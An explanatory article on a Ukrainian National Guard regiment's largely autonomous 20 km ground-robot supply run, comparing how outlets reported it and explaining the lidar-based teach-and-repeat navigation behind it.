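# The Lava Regiment's Autonomous Ground Robot Mission of Nearly 20 km

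## Ground robots at the Ukrainian front and how they are driven

A ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle that moves on land. Military sources usually call it a UGV, for unmanned ground vehicle, or NRK in Ukrainian. Ukraine's army uses these robots, mostly low carts on wheels or tracks, to carry ammunition, food and water to soldiers at the front and to bring the wounded back. A person nearly always steers the robot remotely. In autumn 2026 the Lava regiment, a unit of Ukraine's National Guard, reported a supply run of nearly 20 km on which software did most of the steering. *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First*, an article from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, presented the run as the first of its kind. Such runs are of interest because remote control has weaknesses.

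### Why supplies travel by robot

The kill zone is the belt on both sides of the front in which drones can find and strike almost anything that moves. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*, reconnaissance drones watch the ground constantly, and whatever they spot soon comes under fire from artillery or from FPV drones, small attack aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. In some sectors, reaching a position is now more dangerous than holding it. Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles* estimates the zone's depth at 5 to 30 miles (8 to 48 km), while RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) puts the danger within 20 km of the front line. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Ukraine's defence technology incubator Brave1, told Altman in a May interview for *Inside The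 Effort To Build Ukraine’s Ground Robot Arsenal* (2026) that the last 10 to 15 km are the worst for supply.

Trucks and pickups used to cover that distance. According to Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, FPV drones have effectively stopped them, along with the vehicles that rotate troops or collect casualties. Soldiers then have to carry supplies on their backs. Vasyl Korenovskyi, a director of the robot manufacturer RoverTech, told UNITED24 Media that moving 500 kg can take up to ten soldiers, each carrying 40 to 50 kg. One robot can carry the same load and make several trips in a night. Korenovskyi has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the arithmetic is easy to check, and 500 kg is an ordinary load for these machines. The types in use carry between 200 and 700 kg, according to Indyukhova (2026), in *Russia and Ukraine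 wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s VATAG Ground Robot Can Now Travel for Up to 12 Hours* describes a larger vehicle that hauls 2 tonnes and has a range of 100 km.

A robot is also much cheaper than a truck, and it is smaller and lower, which makes it harder to spot. When a drone destroys it, the operator survives. RAND considers losing machines instead of people a necessity for Ukraine, which is fighting a larger opponent and struggles to recruit. An analysis in War on the Rocks cautions against reading too much into the Ukrainian case. The front there moves little and the robots travel the same supply routes repeatedly, whereas an army fighting far from home would have to bring spare parts, repair teams and communications along with the fleet.

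Ukrainian units' monthly robot missions more than quadrupled in 2026, from 7,511 in January to 11,028 in April, 19,935 in July and 31,398 in October, according to Defence Ministry figures reported in Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). October's total averages about 1,000 a day, and the total for the ten months is about 171,000. For August the ministry first gave 25,143, the number in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, and later corrected it to 25,136. The largest monthly increase was in August, at about 5,200, and the increase had fallen to about 2,900 by October. On 5 December the October figure was still the one being cited, for instance in Charter 97's *Украина в четыре раза увеличила число миссий наземных роботов на фронте* (2026).

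As Ukrinform relays the ministry's wording, the count covers only supply and evacuation missions. Farrell takes the total to include other missions too, and gives no percentage but says the "vast majority" are simple supply runs. Robots also lay and clear mines, scout, launch drones and attack.

The numbers come from Delta, the army's battlefield software. Units log only successful missions there, so the count excludes failed ones. Brave1 specialists verify each mission, and the unit earns points that it can spend on equipment. Because the points encourage units to log their missions, fuller reporting may explain part of the rise, though hardly most of it. The number of units with ground robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026, according to the ministry figures that UNITED24 Media cites. By July the state procurement agency had signed contracts for more than 22,000 robots,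 twice as many as it bought in all of 2025, Charter 97 reports.

### Steering from a distance

Indyukhova watched one remote-controlled run set out from a village on the Kupiansk front, in the Kharkiv region. Around midnight, soldiers hurriedly loaded several robots with combat gear, provisions, fuel and small drones. The first to leave was nicknamed Dream. Its pilot sat 40 km away, and a second crew, at another command post about 20 km away, escorted it with a reconnaissance drone. The plan allowed two hours for the delivery. Halfway there, Dream had to stop because an enemy attack drone had appeared. About an hour later it was attacked, and the crew at the control point watched on their screens as the cargo caught fire. The other deliveries that night got through.

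In this kind of driving, cameras on the robot film the ground ahead, an onboard computer compresses the picture, and a transmitter sends it over the data link to the operator's screen. The operator decides where to go and moves the controls. The command travels back over the link, the motors respond, and the next pictures show the result. This loop repeats many times a second while the robot is moving.

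Video needs far more data than steering commands, so a weak link degrades the video first. According to the Space.com article *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*, the Starlink satellite terminals on Ukrainian robots sometimes get as little as 10 megabits per second, which degrades the video. Vadym Burukin, who heads the drone start-up Huless, told Space.com that fast driving requires at least 30 frames per second, and that at ten frames a fast robot is very likely to drive into a minefield or a tree. A vehicle at 20 km/h moves about 5.6 metres each second, so the operator gets a new picture every 19 cm at 30 frames per second, but only every 56 cm at ten.

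Delay is a separate problem, and more bandwidth does not necessarily reduce it. The operator sees the ground as it was a moment ago, and the command reaches the robot later still. Carnegie Mellon University's *Long Distance Teleoperation* describes a test in which six operators near Washington, DC, drove a utility vehicle over a 1 km course in California. Their satellite link had a round-trip delay of about 0.75 seconds, in which a vehicle at 20 km/h covers some four metres. Starlink's satellites orbit far lower than the one in that test, so its signals take much less time, but compression, transmission and the operator's reaction still add to the delay. The usual remedy is to drive slowly, which keeps the robot in view of enemy drones for longer in the kill zone.

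Video from the robot is flat, even when it is sharp and arrives with little delay. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, whose author once worked with a bomb-disposal robot, notes that onboard sensors can leave a human operator with too little sense of depth. This hardly matters on a road, but among shell holes and ditches it can determine whether the robot reaches its destination.

### Radio, Starlink and fibre-optic cable

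A direct radio link doesn't depend on a satellite or an outside company, but it works best when nothing stands between the two antennas. The bomb-disposal team in the Modern War Institute's account regularly lost contact with its robot around buildings and ditches, and this was the most common reason its missions failed. Rises and tree lines block a ground robot's signal more easily than an aerial drone's. Bad weather also weakens the signal, and the enemy can jam it, as RAND points out. One solution is to put a relay on an aerial drone that both the operator and the robot can reach.

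Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, lets an operator drive a robot from anywhere with a connection. The robot carries a terminal that needs a clear view of the sky. A Latvian soldier quoted in Developments Today's *Autonomy still depends on connectivity* said dense foliage quickly degrades the link to the Natrix, a Latvian-made ground robot. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline* reports that a Starlink terminal uses GPS to work out its own position before it can connect to a satellite, and that heavy jamming can cut the connection completely.

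Starlink's owner can also switch the service off. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink*, Russian soldiers had to steer ground robots from nearby with handheld consoles after their forces lost access to Starlink. That put the operators back in the danger the robots were supposed to keep them out of.

Fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming. The robot unspools a thin glass thread behind it, which carries video and commands as light. But the cable's length limits the robot's range, and a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can sever it. Many FPV drones still use fibre because they make a one-way trip, whereas a supply robot has to come back. Hrytseniuk told Altman that this is why only a very small percentage of ground robots use fibre.

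No single link works everywhere, so crews combine several. The unit that CEPA describes uses Wi-Fi bridges, fibre and several mesh networks, in which each radio relays the others' signals. The Natrix has two radios besides its Starlink terminal. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* also finds that satellite links need radio backups and airborne relays. Backups help most when the links fail for different reasons. In a dense wood, satellite and radio links may well fail together, because trees block the terminal's view of the sky and weaken the radio signal.

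### From remote control to autonomous driving

In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, the communications expert Serhii Beskrestnov, known as Flash, calls communication the most important and most difficult issue with ground robots. A robot under pure remote control drops out of the mission when it loses its link. Often it stops, and a stationary vehicle in the kill zone is an easy target. Software that could keep the robot driving through a gap in coverage would turn many of these losses into short interruptions.

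Armies also have reason to want such software because it could save operators' time. Under remote control, someone has to watch the screen for the whole journey. If an average delivery took the two hours planned for Dream (the true average may be quite different), operators would have spent more than 60,000 hours at the controls for October's missions, not counting return trips. Some journeys are far longer, such as the one described in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026). RAND likewise notes that remote control protects soldiers but does not drastically reduce the number an army needs.

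Ground robots vary in how much of the driving a person does, from all of it to none. Under remote control, the person does everything. In assisted driving, the person still steers, but software takes over part of the work or makes it easier. In the Carnegie Mellon project, an example of assisted driving, operators could follow a "virtual leader", a computer-generated image of the vehicle at its predicted position, through a landscape that showed safe ground in green and obstacles in red. This makes up for delay but not for a lost link, because a person still has to steer.

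In autonomous driving, people choose the mission and set the route, and the robot steers itself along it. The operator can watch and step in, but the robot does not need a command every fraction of a second and can keep driving if the link breaks. It must interpret its surroundings by itself, which takes a lot of computing power. RAND notes that an on-board computer makes each robot more expensive and complicated. A computer elsewhere would have to send its instructions over the link, so the robot would depend on that link again.

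In the spring of 2026, operators still drove most Ukrainian ground robots by remote control. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads the ground robot department at Brave1, told UNITED24 Media that the operator controls the platform, monitors it and makes the key decisions. RAND wrote in April that autonomy was used mainly for narrow tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator, and not yet for driving. That autumn, however, Ukrainian units and manufacturers publicized runs in which robots drove themselves.

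Developers tend to add autonomy piece by piece. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes standalone modules that give different vehicles functions such as navigation or target recognition. The modules are compact chips with software and sometimes cameras. Autonomous driving is therefore separate from autonomous use of weapons. A robot that steers itself to a trench with a load of water is not an autonomous weapon, because an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

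One journey can also combine several ways of driving. The software may drive along a long field track, then the operator may steer at a wrecked bridge before the software resumes. A stretch where the operator steers a robot that had been driving itself is called a takeover. Two runs of equal length can both be called "autonomous" even if one had no takeovers and the other had a dozen, so it is useful to know how many kilometres the operator drove and why.

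## What the Lava regiment reported about the run

In October 2026, the Lava regiment reported that an operator had driven 1.4 km of the 20 km supply route and the robot had driven itself for the rest. When the run returned to the news a month later, several outlets did not mention the operator's driving, and UNITED24 Media wrote that the robot had covered the distance "without human intervention".

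### The regiment

According to Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces*, the National Guard's 2nd Khartiia Corps formed Lava as a battalion in September 2025 to bring together the uncrewed systems that Khartiia and the corps's other brigades had developed. Its main tasks were deep reconnaissance and precision strikes behind Russian lines. It had fixed-wing drones, multirotor drones and ground robots, and its own laboratories maintained the equipment and developed new models. The battalion grew into a regiment in early April 2026, with plans for more strikes deep in the Russian rear and for autonomous combat systems.

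The Lava regiment has a ground robot battalion, commanded by Andrii Kopach, call sign Matematyk ("Mathematician"). The unit had already attacked a Russian position in Kupiansk in February 2026 using only robots and drones. Almost every published detail of the run comes from Kopach or the regiment's statements. Lava recruits its own pilots, engineers and developers, so it benefits from good publicity.

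### The October announcement

The regiment made the run public on 28 October 2026. That evening Militarnyi, a Ukrainian military news site, published *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026), based on what the unit had told it. Less than an hour later, the Kharkiv news outlet Objectiv published *На Харківському напрямку НРК вперше виконав місію під управлінням ШІ* (2026), which links to a video on Instagram and quotes the regiment and Kopach at greater length.

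Both articles describe a 20 km supply run in the Kharkiv sector. Another robot had scanned the route with lidar, and the supply robot used software from Apex.AI to follow the resulting terrain model. It drove 93% of the way autonomously. The operator could adjust its track and set its speed on individual stretches, but took over the steering for only 1.4 km.

In a statement quoted by Objectiv, the regiment said it wanted the software because steering a ground robot takes hours of concentration and a single mistake can end the mission. It expected AI to relieve its operators, reduce human error and make the robots less dependent on a constant link. Kopach said the operator was turning from a driver into a dispatcher, who monitors the robot's movement and steps in only when necessary. He eventually wants one dispatcher to look after several robots, and he named evacuation as the next stage.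 He also said the run had shown that autonomous ground systems were ready for real combat conditions, though a single run is limited evidence for that.

The figures are consistent, since subtracting 1.4 km from 20 km leaves 18.6 km, which is exactly 93% of 20 km. Someone probably calculated the percentage from the two distances, so it doesn't confirm them independently. Militarnyi rounded the 18.6 km up to 19 for its headline. The 20 km may also be rounded, but this would change little, since a 1.4 km takeover on a 19.5 km route would still leave about 93%.

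On the morning of 29 October, the Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal published *Водій в зоні ризику більше не потрібен* (2026) in its motoring section, Auto24, and *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах* (2026) in its military section. Both gave the same figures. In a photo caption, Auto24 added that the operator had intervened only once, which would make the 1.4 km one continuous takeover. The military section mentioned that the regiment also wanted to use the technology for combat tasks.

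Four articles give identical figures. All four rely on material from the regiment or its corps, and all four repeat Kopach's point that operators no longer have to steer all the time. Their agreement makes a copying error unlikely, but it is not evidence that the regiment measured the route correctly or described the run completely.

### The reports of late November

A second round of articles began on 28 November. That evening Charter 97, a Belarusian news site unrelated to the similarly named Khartiia corps, reported in Russian that the robot had covered almost 20 km "without the operator's participation" and linked to a video on Facebook. Soon afterwards, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026), published by Euromaidan Press, described a run of almost 20 km "with no one steering".

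UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government project that publishes in English and Spanish, reported the run on 29 November, citing the same Facebook video as Charter 97. It has an obvious interest in presenting Ukrainian military technology well. Much of its article agrees with the October reports, including the laser scan, the cameras that detect obstacles and the hope of better evacuations. However, the article omits the takeover, and after the editors updated it on 30 November, it still said that no human had intervened.

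InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), also published on 30 November, gives a more detailed account. It summarizes an interview that Kopach gave to "Donbas Realii", a Radio Liberty project. InternetUA took the summary from mind.ua, another Ukrainian site. According to this account, the robot drove more than 90% of the route by itself and steered around obstacles, and the operator took over only before dense vegetation.

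InternetUA's second-hand account is the most informative of the November reports and the least flattering. It gives the reason for the takeover and reports that the software can currently manage only 20–30% of typical routes on average. The tone may differ because an interviewer can ask about weaknesses that a unit has no reason to mention in its own video.

| Date (2026) | Report | Who drove | What was "first" |
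|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Militarnyi | Software 93% of 20 km, operator 1.4 km | The regiment's first autonomous supply mission |
| 28 October | Objectiv | Same figures | First "in history" (the outlet); first of its kind in combat conditions (the regiment) |
| 29 October | Auto24 | Same figures, one intervention | World's first combat supply mission driven by AI |
| 29 October | 24 Kanal | Same figures | First such mission in combat conditions |
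| 28 November | Charter 97 | Almost 20 km without the operator | First in the world to use an AI-driven ground robot in battle |
| 29 November | Mukhina | Almost 20 km with no one steering | No such claim in the headline |
| 29 November | UNITED24 Media | Nearly 20 km without human intervention | World's first reported autonomous combat mission |
| 30 November | InternetUA | Software over 90%, operator before dense vegetation | No such claim |

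### Whether a human intervened

The robot drove 18.6 km without anyone steering it, and "nearly 20 km" is a fair description of that distance. The sentence in UNITED24 Media is therefore correct on a generous reading. But readers who don't know about the takeover will think nobody steered at any point on the mission, which contradicts the regiment's own figures.

Accounts of the run began to omit the operator's takeover on the first day. Militarnyi embedded an X post dated 28 October in which a user credited the robot with driving 20 km by itself. Auto24 made a similar error in its photo caption, writing that AI guided the robot along the whole route but also that the operator intervened once.

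The operator could also intervene without steering, by correcting the track or changing the speed while the software drove. The October figures show only who was steering, and it is unknown whether the operator intervened in these other ways on this run. The 18.6 km may therefore include stretches where a person helped without taking over.

The November articles most probably describe the same run as the October reports, in shortened form. The regiment, the approximate distance and the method are the same, and the November articles again present the run as a first, which a repeat could not be. A second run without any takeover would also have been a clear improvement, and Kopach would have had good reason to mention it. Yet the run he described to Radio Liberty, in the interview that InternetUA summarized at the end of November, still included a takeover. A second run remains possible in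 principle, because none of the reports gives a date for the run and the videos they link to are on different platforms.

### Who first called it a world first

The regiment's own claim in October was comparatively modest. According to Objectiv, the regiment called the run the first autonomous supply mission of its kind in combat conditions. This arguably implies a world first, since the claim is not limited to a country or army, but the regiment did not state that explicitly. Militarnyi was the most cautious, calling the run the regiment's first.

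The phrase "first in the world" was in use by 9:09 a.m. on 29 October, when Auto24 used it in its own voice rather than in a quotation. Auto24 cites a video from the Khartiia corps, which may or may not have used the same words. The claim appeared in UNITED24 Media a month later, so it did not originate there.

The November articles also changed the claim about what the robot was first to do. In October, the claim was about a supply mission in combat conditions. Charter 97 said the robot was used "in battle", and UNITED24 Media called the run a "combat mission", which many readers will take to mean an attack. UNITED24 Media's article described the first "reported" mission, which allows for earlier runs that were not made public, but its headline omits this qualification.

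Within days, on 2 December, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) made a competing claim, calling a mission by the Achilles brigade and the company Tencore the world's first. But Katola notes that Tencore had earlier called its first combat mission only "maybe" the world's first.

### What the reports leave out

For an event with this much coverage, a surprising number of basic facts are missing:

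- The date of the run. Militarnyi captions its stills from the corps's video as testing in October 2026, so the run probably took place that month, on or before the 28th.
- The robot's model. The stills come without a name for the vehicle, and the photographs in the November articles are no help. The one in UNITED24 Media shows soldiers of the 22nd Separate Mechanized Brigade with a robot in May, and the one in Mukhina's article shows another regiment's robot.
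- The load. The October articles call this a supply run, but no outlet reports what the robot carried, how much it weighed or who received it.
- The direction of travel. If the 20 km led one way, from the rear to a position, the robot could have crossed the whole belt that RAND considers dangerous. If they include the return journey, it went only about 10 km out.
- The speed and duration. At a steady 5 km/h the route would take four hours, and at 10 km/h two. The difference matters both for the difficulty of the driving and for the time that enemy drones have to find the robot.
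- The danger on the way. The phrase "combat conditions" leaves open how close the robot came to Russian positions and whether anything attacked it.

The state of the data link is a more serious omission, because the regiment presents independence from the link as one of the main benefits. The link must have worked on the 1.4 km that the operator drove, despite the dense vegetation. For the other 18.6 km, nobody has said whether the connection ever dropped or whether the crew switched it off as a test. If the operator had live video and could have stepped in the whole time, the run demonstrates that the software can steer, but not that the robot would have got through a long gap in coverage. Charter 97 writes that operators can control the robot remotely regardless of communication problems, which can't be right because remote control needs a link. In October the regiment had claimed only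 that the robot would depend less on a constant link.

The regiment carried out field trials of the system, but the number of attempts is also unknown. Success on the first try would be much stronger evidence that the system is reliable than success after a dozen failures on the same track. One completed run also can't show whether autonomous driving makes a robot more or less likely to survive. According to InternetUA, ground robots on active parts of the front usually last only three or four missions. That corresponds to losing very roughly a fifth to a third of them on each mission, so an ordinary remote-controlled robot would also survive most trips.

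Finally, no outlet mentions an outside observer. The regiment helped write the technical requirements for the software and tested it in the field, so it was reporting on a system it had helped develop. Brave1 verifies such runs when they are logged in the Delta software, so if Lava logged this one, Brave1 should be able to confirm at least that it took place, but none of the articles cites such a confirmation.

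## How the robot followed its route

The Lava regiment's supply robot followed a 3D model of the terrain that another robot had recorded with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. According to 24 Kanal, the supply robot's cameras detected the road, verges and obstacles. Auto24 reports that an on-board computer chose the manoeuvres.

Roboticists call this approach "teach and repeat". A vehicle covers a route once, usually with a person steering, and a robot later drives the same route by itself. Neither the regiment nor its suppliers has published their algorithms. The robotics literature describes a standard method for each step, but Lava's software may differ in places.

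| Step | Reported about Lava's system | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Another robot scans the route with lidar | Who steers that robot, and how long before the supply run it goes |
| 3D model | Software builds it from the scan | How detailed it is |
| Localisation | The supply robot finds its way by the model | Whether it has its own lidar or uses satellite navigation |
| Recognition | Cameras pick out road, verges and obstacles in real time | Whether this works at night |
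| Path choice | An on-board computer chooses the manoeuvres | How far the robot may stray from the mapped route |
| Supervision | The operator can correct the track, set speeds or take over | What the operator sees on the screen |

### Building the map

A lidar sends out a short laser pulse and times the reflection. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has gone 60 m, and the object that reflected it is 30 m away. The sensor also records the direction of the pulse, so each reflection gives one point in space. A modest lidar collects about 300,000 points a second, which form a point cloud.

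Each scan shows the surroundings from where the robot was when it took the scan. To join the scans into one map, software has to work out the robot's position and heading for each one. It usually lines up each new scan with the previous ones, using wheel sensors and gyroscopes to help. Small errors accumulate, so the far end of a 20 km map may be tens of metres from its true position.

This distortion does little harm by itself. If the map puts a bend in the track 30 m too far east, it also puts the trees around the bend 30 m too far east, so a robot that finds its position by those trees will still turn in the right place. The map only has to be accurate over the next few dozen metres. The distortion becomes a problem when someone adds information from elsewhere, such as a delivery point given in satellite coordinates.

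A map of this kind is also small enough to store on the supply robot, so the robot does not need the data link to work out where it is. Scanning 20 km at 5 km/h takes four hours and yields about 4.3 billion points, most of them redundant. If the software keeps one point for every 10 cm square in a strip 40 m wide, 80 million remain, which take up roughly 1 GB.

### Why the robot needs the map

A robot can also estimate its position from its own movement, by counting wheel turns and measuring changes of direction, but the errors add up. If the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled, it will be wrong by 186 m after 18.6 km, the distance that Lava's robot drove by itself. A cart 1 m wide in the middle of a track 3 m wide has only 1 m to spare on each side, so a sideways drift of 1% would take its wheels off the track after 100 m, or 72 seconds at 5 km/h.

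The example assumes the whole error is sideways, which happens when the robot's estimate of its heading is off by about 0.6 degrees. Wheel slip mostly causes errors along the track. In mud, wheels may turn 10% further than the robot moves, which puts its estimated position 10 m too far ahead after 100 m. On a straight track this is harmless, but at the next bend the robot would turn 10 m too early.

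Satellite navigation would keep the error from growing, but jamming is common near the front. Even without jamming, an ordinary receiver can be off by several metres, which is more than the robot can tolerate. Cameras can keep a robot between two visible verges without a map, but they can't determine which branch of a fork leads to the delivery point, and they help little where the verge has disappeared. The robot therefore needs regular corrections from the map.

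### Matching scans to the map

If the supply robot has its own lidar, it can localise itself by fitting its latest scan onto the stored map. The classic method is called iterative closest point, which Paul Besl and Neil McKay described in 1992. It works as follows:

1. The software places the scan on the map at the position estimated from the wheels.
2. It pairs each point of the scan with the nearest point of the map.
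3. It calculates the rotation and shift that bring the pairs closest together.
4. It moves the scan accordingly, forms new pairs and repeats the process until the position hardly changes.

In the third step, the software minimises the sum of the squared distances between the paired points:

E(R, t) = Σᵢ ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

Here pᵢ is a point of the scan, qᵢ is the map point paired with it, R is the rotation and t is the shift. For a given set of pairs, the best rotation and shift can be calculated exactly. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives the rotation, and the shift then moves the centre of the rotated scan points onto the centre of the paired map points.

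Suppose the map contains three tree trunks at (10, 2), (14, −3) and (20, 4), where the first number is metres ahead and the second is metres to the left. With the robot at its estimated position, the same trunks appear in the scan at (9.2, 2.5), (13.3, −2.6) and (19.0, 4.6). If the heading is correct, the best shift is the average difference, 0.83 m forward and 0.50 m to the right. This shift reduces the sum of the squared distances between matching trunks from 2.90 to 0.07 square metres. The robot is therefore 0.83 m further along the track and half a metre further right than estimated from its wheels. The remaining 0.07 square metres comes from measurement errors, which no shift can remove.

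A typical lidar completes ten scans a second. At 10 km/h, the robot moves 28 cm between scans, and a 1% drift over that distance is about 3 mm. Correcting the robot's position with each scan leaves the error almost no time to grow.

The method can fail if the first estimate of the robot's position is poor. If the estimate is several metres off, the software may match a trunk to the wrong tree and settle on a false position where the fit looks acceptable. The method also needs distinctive surroundings. Between two long, straight tree lines, the scan fits nearly as well 5 m further on, so it fixes the robot's position across the track but not along it. In an open field, it may not fix either. The robot then has to rely on its wheel estimate until it reaches a building, a bend or a group of trees.

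Without a lidar on the supply robot, localisation is harder, because the software has to match camera pictures to a map of laser points. This can work, especially if the scanning robot also took pictures, but light and weather change how a place looks more than they change its shape. It is unclear from the reports whether Lava's supply robot had a lidar. The Azerbaijani news site Haqqin.az mentions "cameras and sensors" on the moving robot, which could well include a lidar.

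### Recognising the road and obstacles

The map shows where the road was at the time of the scan, so the robot relies on its cameras to detect what is there now. The usual technique is semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns every pixel of a picture to a class such as track, grass, tree or water. Developers train the network on thousands of pictures labelled by hand.

Pictures from self-driving cars are of limited use here, since they mostly show asphalt, kerbs and lane markings. The U.S. Army's *Research advances autonomous off-road navigation* describes two collections that its research laboratory created to fill the gap. The first, RUGD, came out in 2019 and contains only labelled images. Its successor, RELLIS-3D, also has labelled lidar data. Neither collection comes from a war zone, so a network trained on them alone would have had no examples of shell craters or burnt-out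 vehicles. Lava's field trials may have supplied such pictures, but nobody has said what data the software was trained on.

According to Autonomous Vehicle International, one of the laboratory's researchers expected that developers could train software on both lidar and camera data, then use it on a robot with only cameras. This would be useful at the front because some night-vision equipment can detect the laser pulses that lidar emits, whereas cameras only receive light. A robot without lidar would also cost less to replace.

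Once the network has found an obstacle in the picture, the software has to work out where it is on the ground. On a low vehicle, small errors in angle cause large errors in distance. For a camera 1 m above flat ground, a pixel 5 degrees below the horizon corresponds to a spot 11.4 m ahead. If a bump tilts the robot by one degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the same spot appears to be 14.3 m ahead, and the robot would start to swerve almost 3 m too late. Gyroscopes can measure the tilt, and a lidar or a second camera can measure the distance directly.

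### Choosing a path

Since people have set the route, the software only has to plan the next short stretch. *Perception and Navigation Algorithms for Legged Robots*, published by a US defence information centre, calls this local planning and defines it as computing a path over a short time from what the sensors pick up within tens of metres. At 10 km/h, a robot with 20 m of clear view covers that distance in about seven seconds.

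Planning software commonly generates many possible paths and gives each one a penalty. The penalty rises the closer a path comes to an obstacle, the further it strays from the mapped line and the more sharply it turns. The robot starts along the path with the lowest penalty, and a fraction of a second later the software repeats the calculation with new pictures. Developers have to decide how much each factor counts. If the penalty for straying from the map is too high, the robot may drive too close to a new crater, and if it is too low, the robot may wander into a smooth-looking field that nobody has checked for mines.

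Suppose a crater covers the left half of a track 3 m wide. A robot 1 m wide can pass along the remaining 1.5 m with 25 cm to spare on each side. If the camera data put the crater's edge 30 cm too far left, a wheel goes into the crater. If the crater covers the whole track, every path near the mapped line is penalized too heavily to use, and the robot has to stop and wait for the operator.

Lava's operator took over before the robot reached the dense vegetation, but it is unclear whether the software had alerted the operator or the operator saw the problem coming. A robot can drive unwatched until it stops if its software can detect situations it can't handle; otherwise, someone must watch throughout to spot trouble in time.

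Correcting the robot's route takes far less data than steering it. A few new map points take up perhaps a few hundred bytes, so the operator can send them over a link too weak for smooth video, and the robot can follow them without further commands. The operator still needs a picture to decide on the correction, but a single still image may be enough.

### Why vegetation defeats the system

A clump of tall grass looks much like a rock in lidar data, because both reflect laser pulses from the middle of the path. *Off-Road Autonomy solutions*, a product page from ARA, which sells software for driverless vehicles, says tall grass, shrubs and bushes can also look like solid obstacles in camera data. A robot that avoids everything in its way will therefore stop in front of plants it could easily push aside.

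ARA addresses this with a filter that examines how dense the points are and how they are arranged. A wall reflects every pulse at about the same distance, whereas grass reflects some pulses from the front and lets others through. If half the pulses get through each metre of grass, a quarter of all the pulses travel at least 2 m into it and an eighth at least 3 m. This spreads the points out in depth, a pattern the software can recognise. If a thicket stops 90% of the pulses within the first half metre, the points are barely spread out and the thicket looks like a wall.

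Even software that correctly classifies grass can miss a stump, a ditch or a mine hidden in it. A robot programmed to stop for grass will get stuck on every overgrown track, but one programmed to drive through it will eventually hit something. An operator can't see through the plants either, but may know the track from earlier trips or have an aerial drone overhead.

On Lava's run, the scanning robot had already travelled the route. If it went through the same vegetation, the way was passable that day, and the software could in principle have relied on this as further evidence. Perhaps the obstacle detection takes priority over the map, which would be a sensible precaution where the ground can change overnight.

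Plants interfere with localisation too. They hide the ground and the tree trunks, and their leaves move in the wind, so two scans from the same spot don't quite match. Dense foliage also weakens satellite and radio links, so the robot tends to need its operator where the connection is worst. Crews like to move under trees to hide from drones, so the routes that suit the software best may be the most exposed to them.

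This helps explain why the software can so far handle only 20–30% of typical routes, which InternetUA attributes to difficult terrain and barriers. If the figure refers to distance, the operator would have to drive 14 to 16 km of a typical 20 km route. On the announced run the operator drove 1.4 km, so the route must have been much easier than usual, though the regiment may not have chosen it for that reason.

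### Craters, mud and darkness

A map starts to go out of date as soon as the scanning robot has passed. Shelling digs craters and brings down trees, and wrecked vehicles appear on the track. The software can still locate the robot if most of the surroundings are unchanged, because it can discard pairs of scan and map points that lie too far apart and use the rest. But a single new crater can block the mapped path, even when the position estimate is still correct.

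Seasonal change is slower but affects everything along the route at once. Lava's run probably took place in October, when trees in the Kharkiv region lose their leaves, so a scan from September would have matched less well. Snow is a bigger problem. When Baril and colleagues tested a lidar-based teach-and-repeat system in a Canadian forest, in *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests* (2022), localisation was impaired by snow that built up and changed the shape of the ground, rather than by falling snow.

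Holes are harder to detect than objects that stick up, and the low build of a supply robot makes this worse. If a lidar is 1 m above the ground and a ditch 1 m wide begins 10 m ahead, a pulse that just clears the near edge hits the far wall only 10 cm below ground level. The sensor registers nothing deeper, so a shallow rut and a deep trench look the same. According to ARA, its software looks for gaps in the data and compares them with the shadows that ordinary obstacles would cast. A previous scan helps with old ditches, because the scanning robot passed close to them, but not with new craters.

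Mud makes the wheel estimate unreliable, as the slip example shows, and can cover the cameras. A picture taken from a distance may show a wet patch but not whether the robot will sink in it. Standing water reflects most laser pulses away from the sensor, so a harmless puddle can leave the same kind of gap in the laser data as a hole.

A lidar works in the dark because it emits its own light. Ordinary cameras need light, and headlights would reveal the robot's position. Thermal cameras work at night, but their images look quite different from daytime colour images, so the network needs separate training for them. Nobody has said what time of day Lava's robot drove, which is an important gap in the reports because crews often send supplies at night.

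### The cost of scanning first

The scanning robot has to cross the same ground as the supply robot, so the enemy gets an extra chance to spot a vehicle on the route. It also carries a lidar, which adds to the loss if a drone destroys it. Repeated trips along one mapped line are predictable, which makes it easier for the enemy to lay mines or wait there with an FPV drone. InternetUA mentions mines and ambushes among the threats operators can watch for when they no longer have to steer.

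The more often crews can reuse the map, the more steering it saves. Suppose an operator steers the scanning robot for the full 20 km, and each later supply run needs 1.4 km of steering. If shelling makes the map useless after one supply run, the operator has steered 21.4 km in total, more than the 20 km an ordinary remote-controlled run would take. If the map lasts for two supply runs, the total is 22.8 km instead of 40, and if it lasts long enough for ten, the total is 34 km instead of 200.

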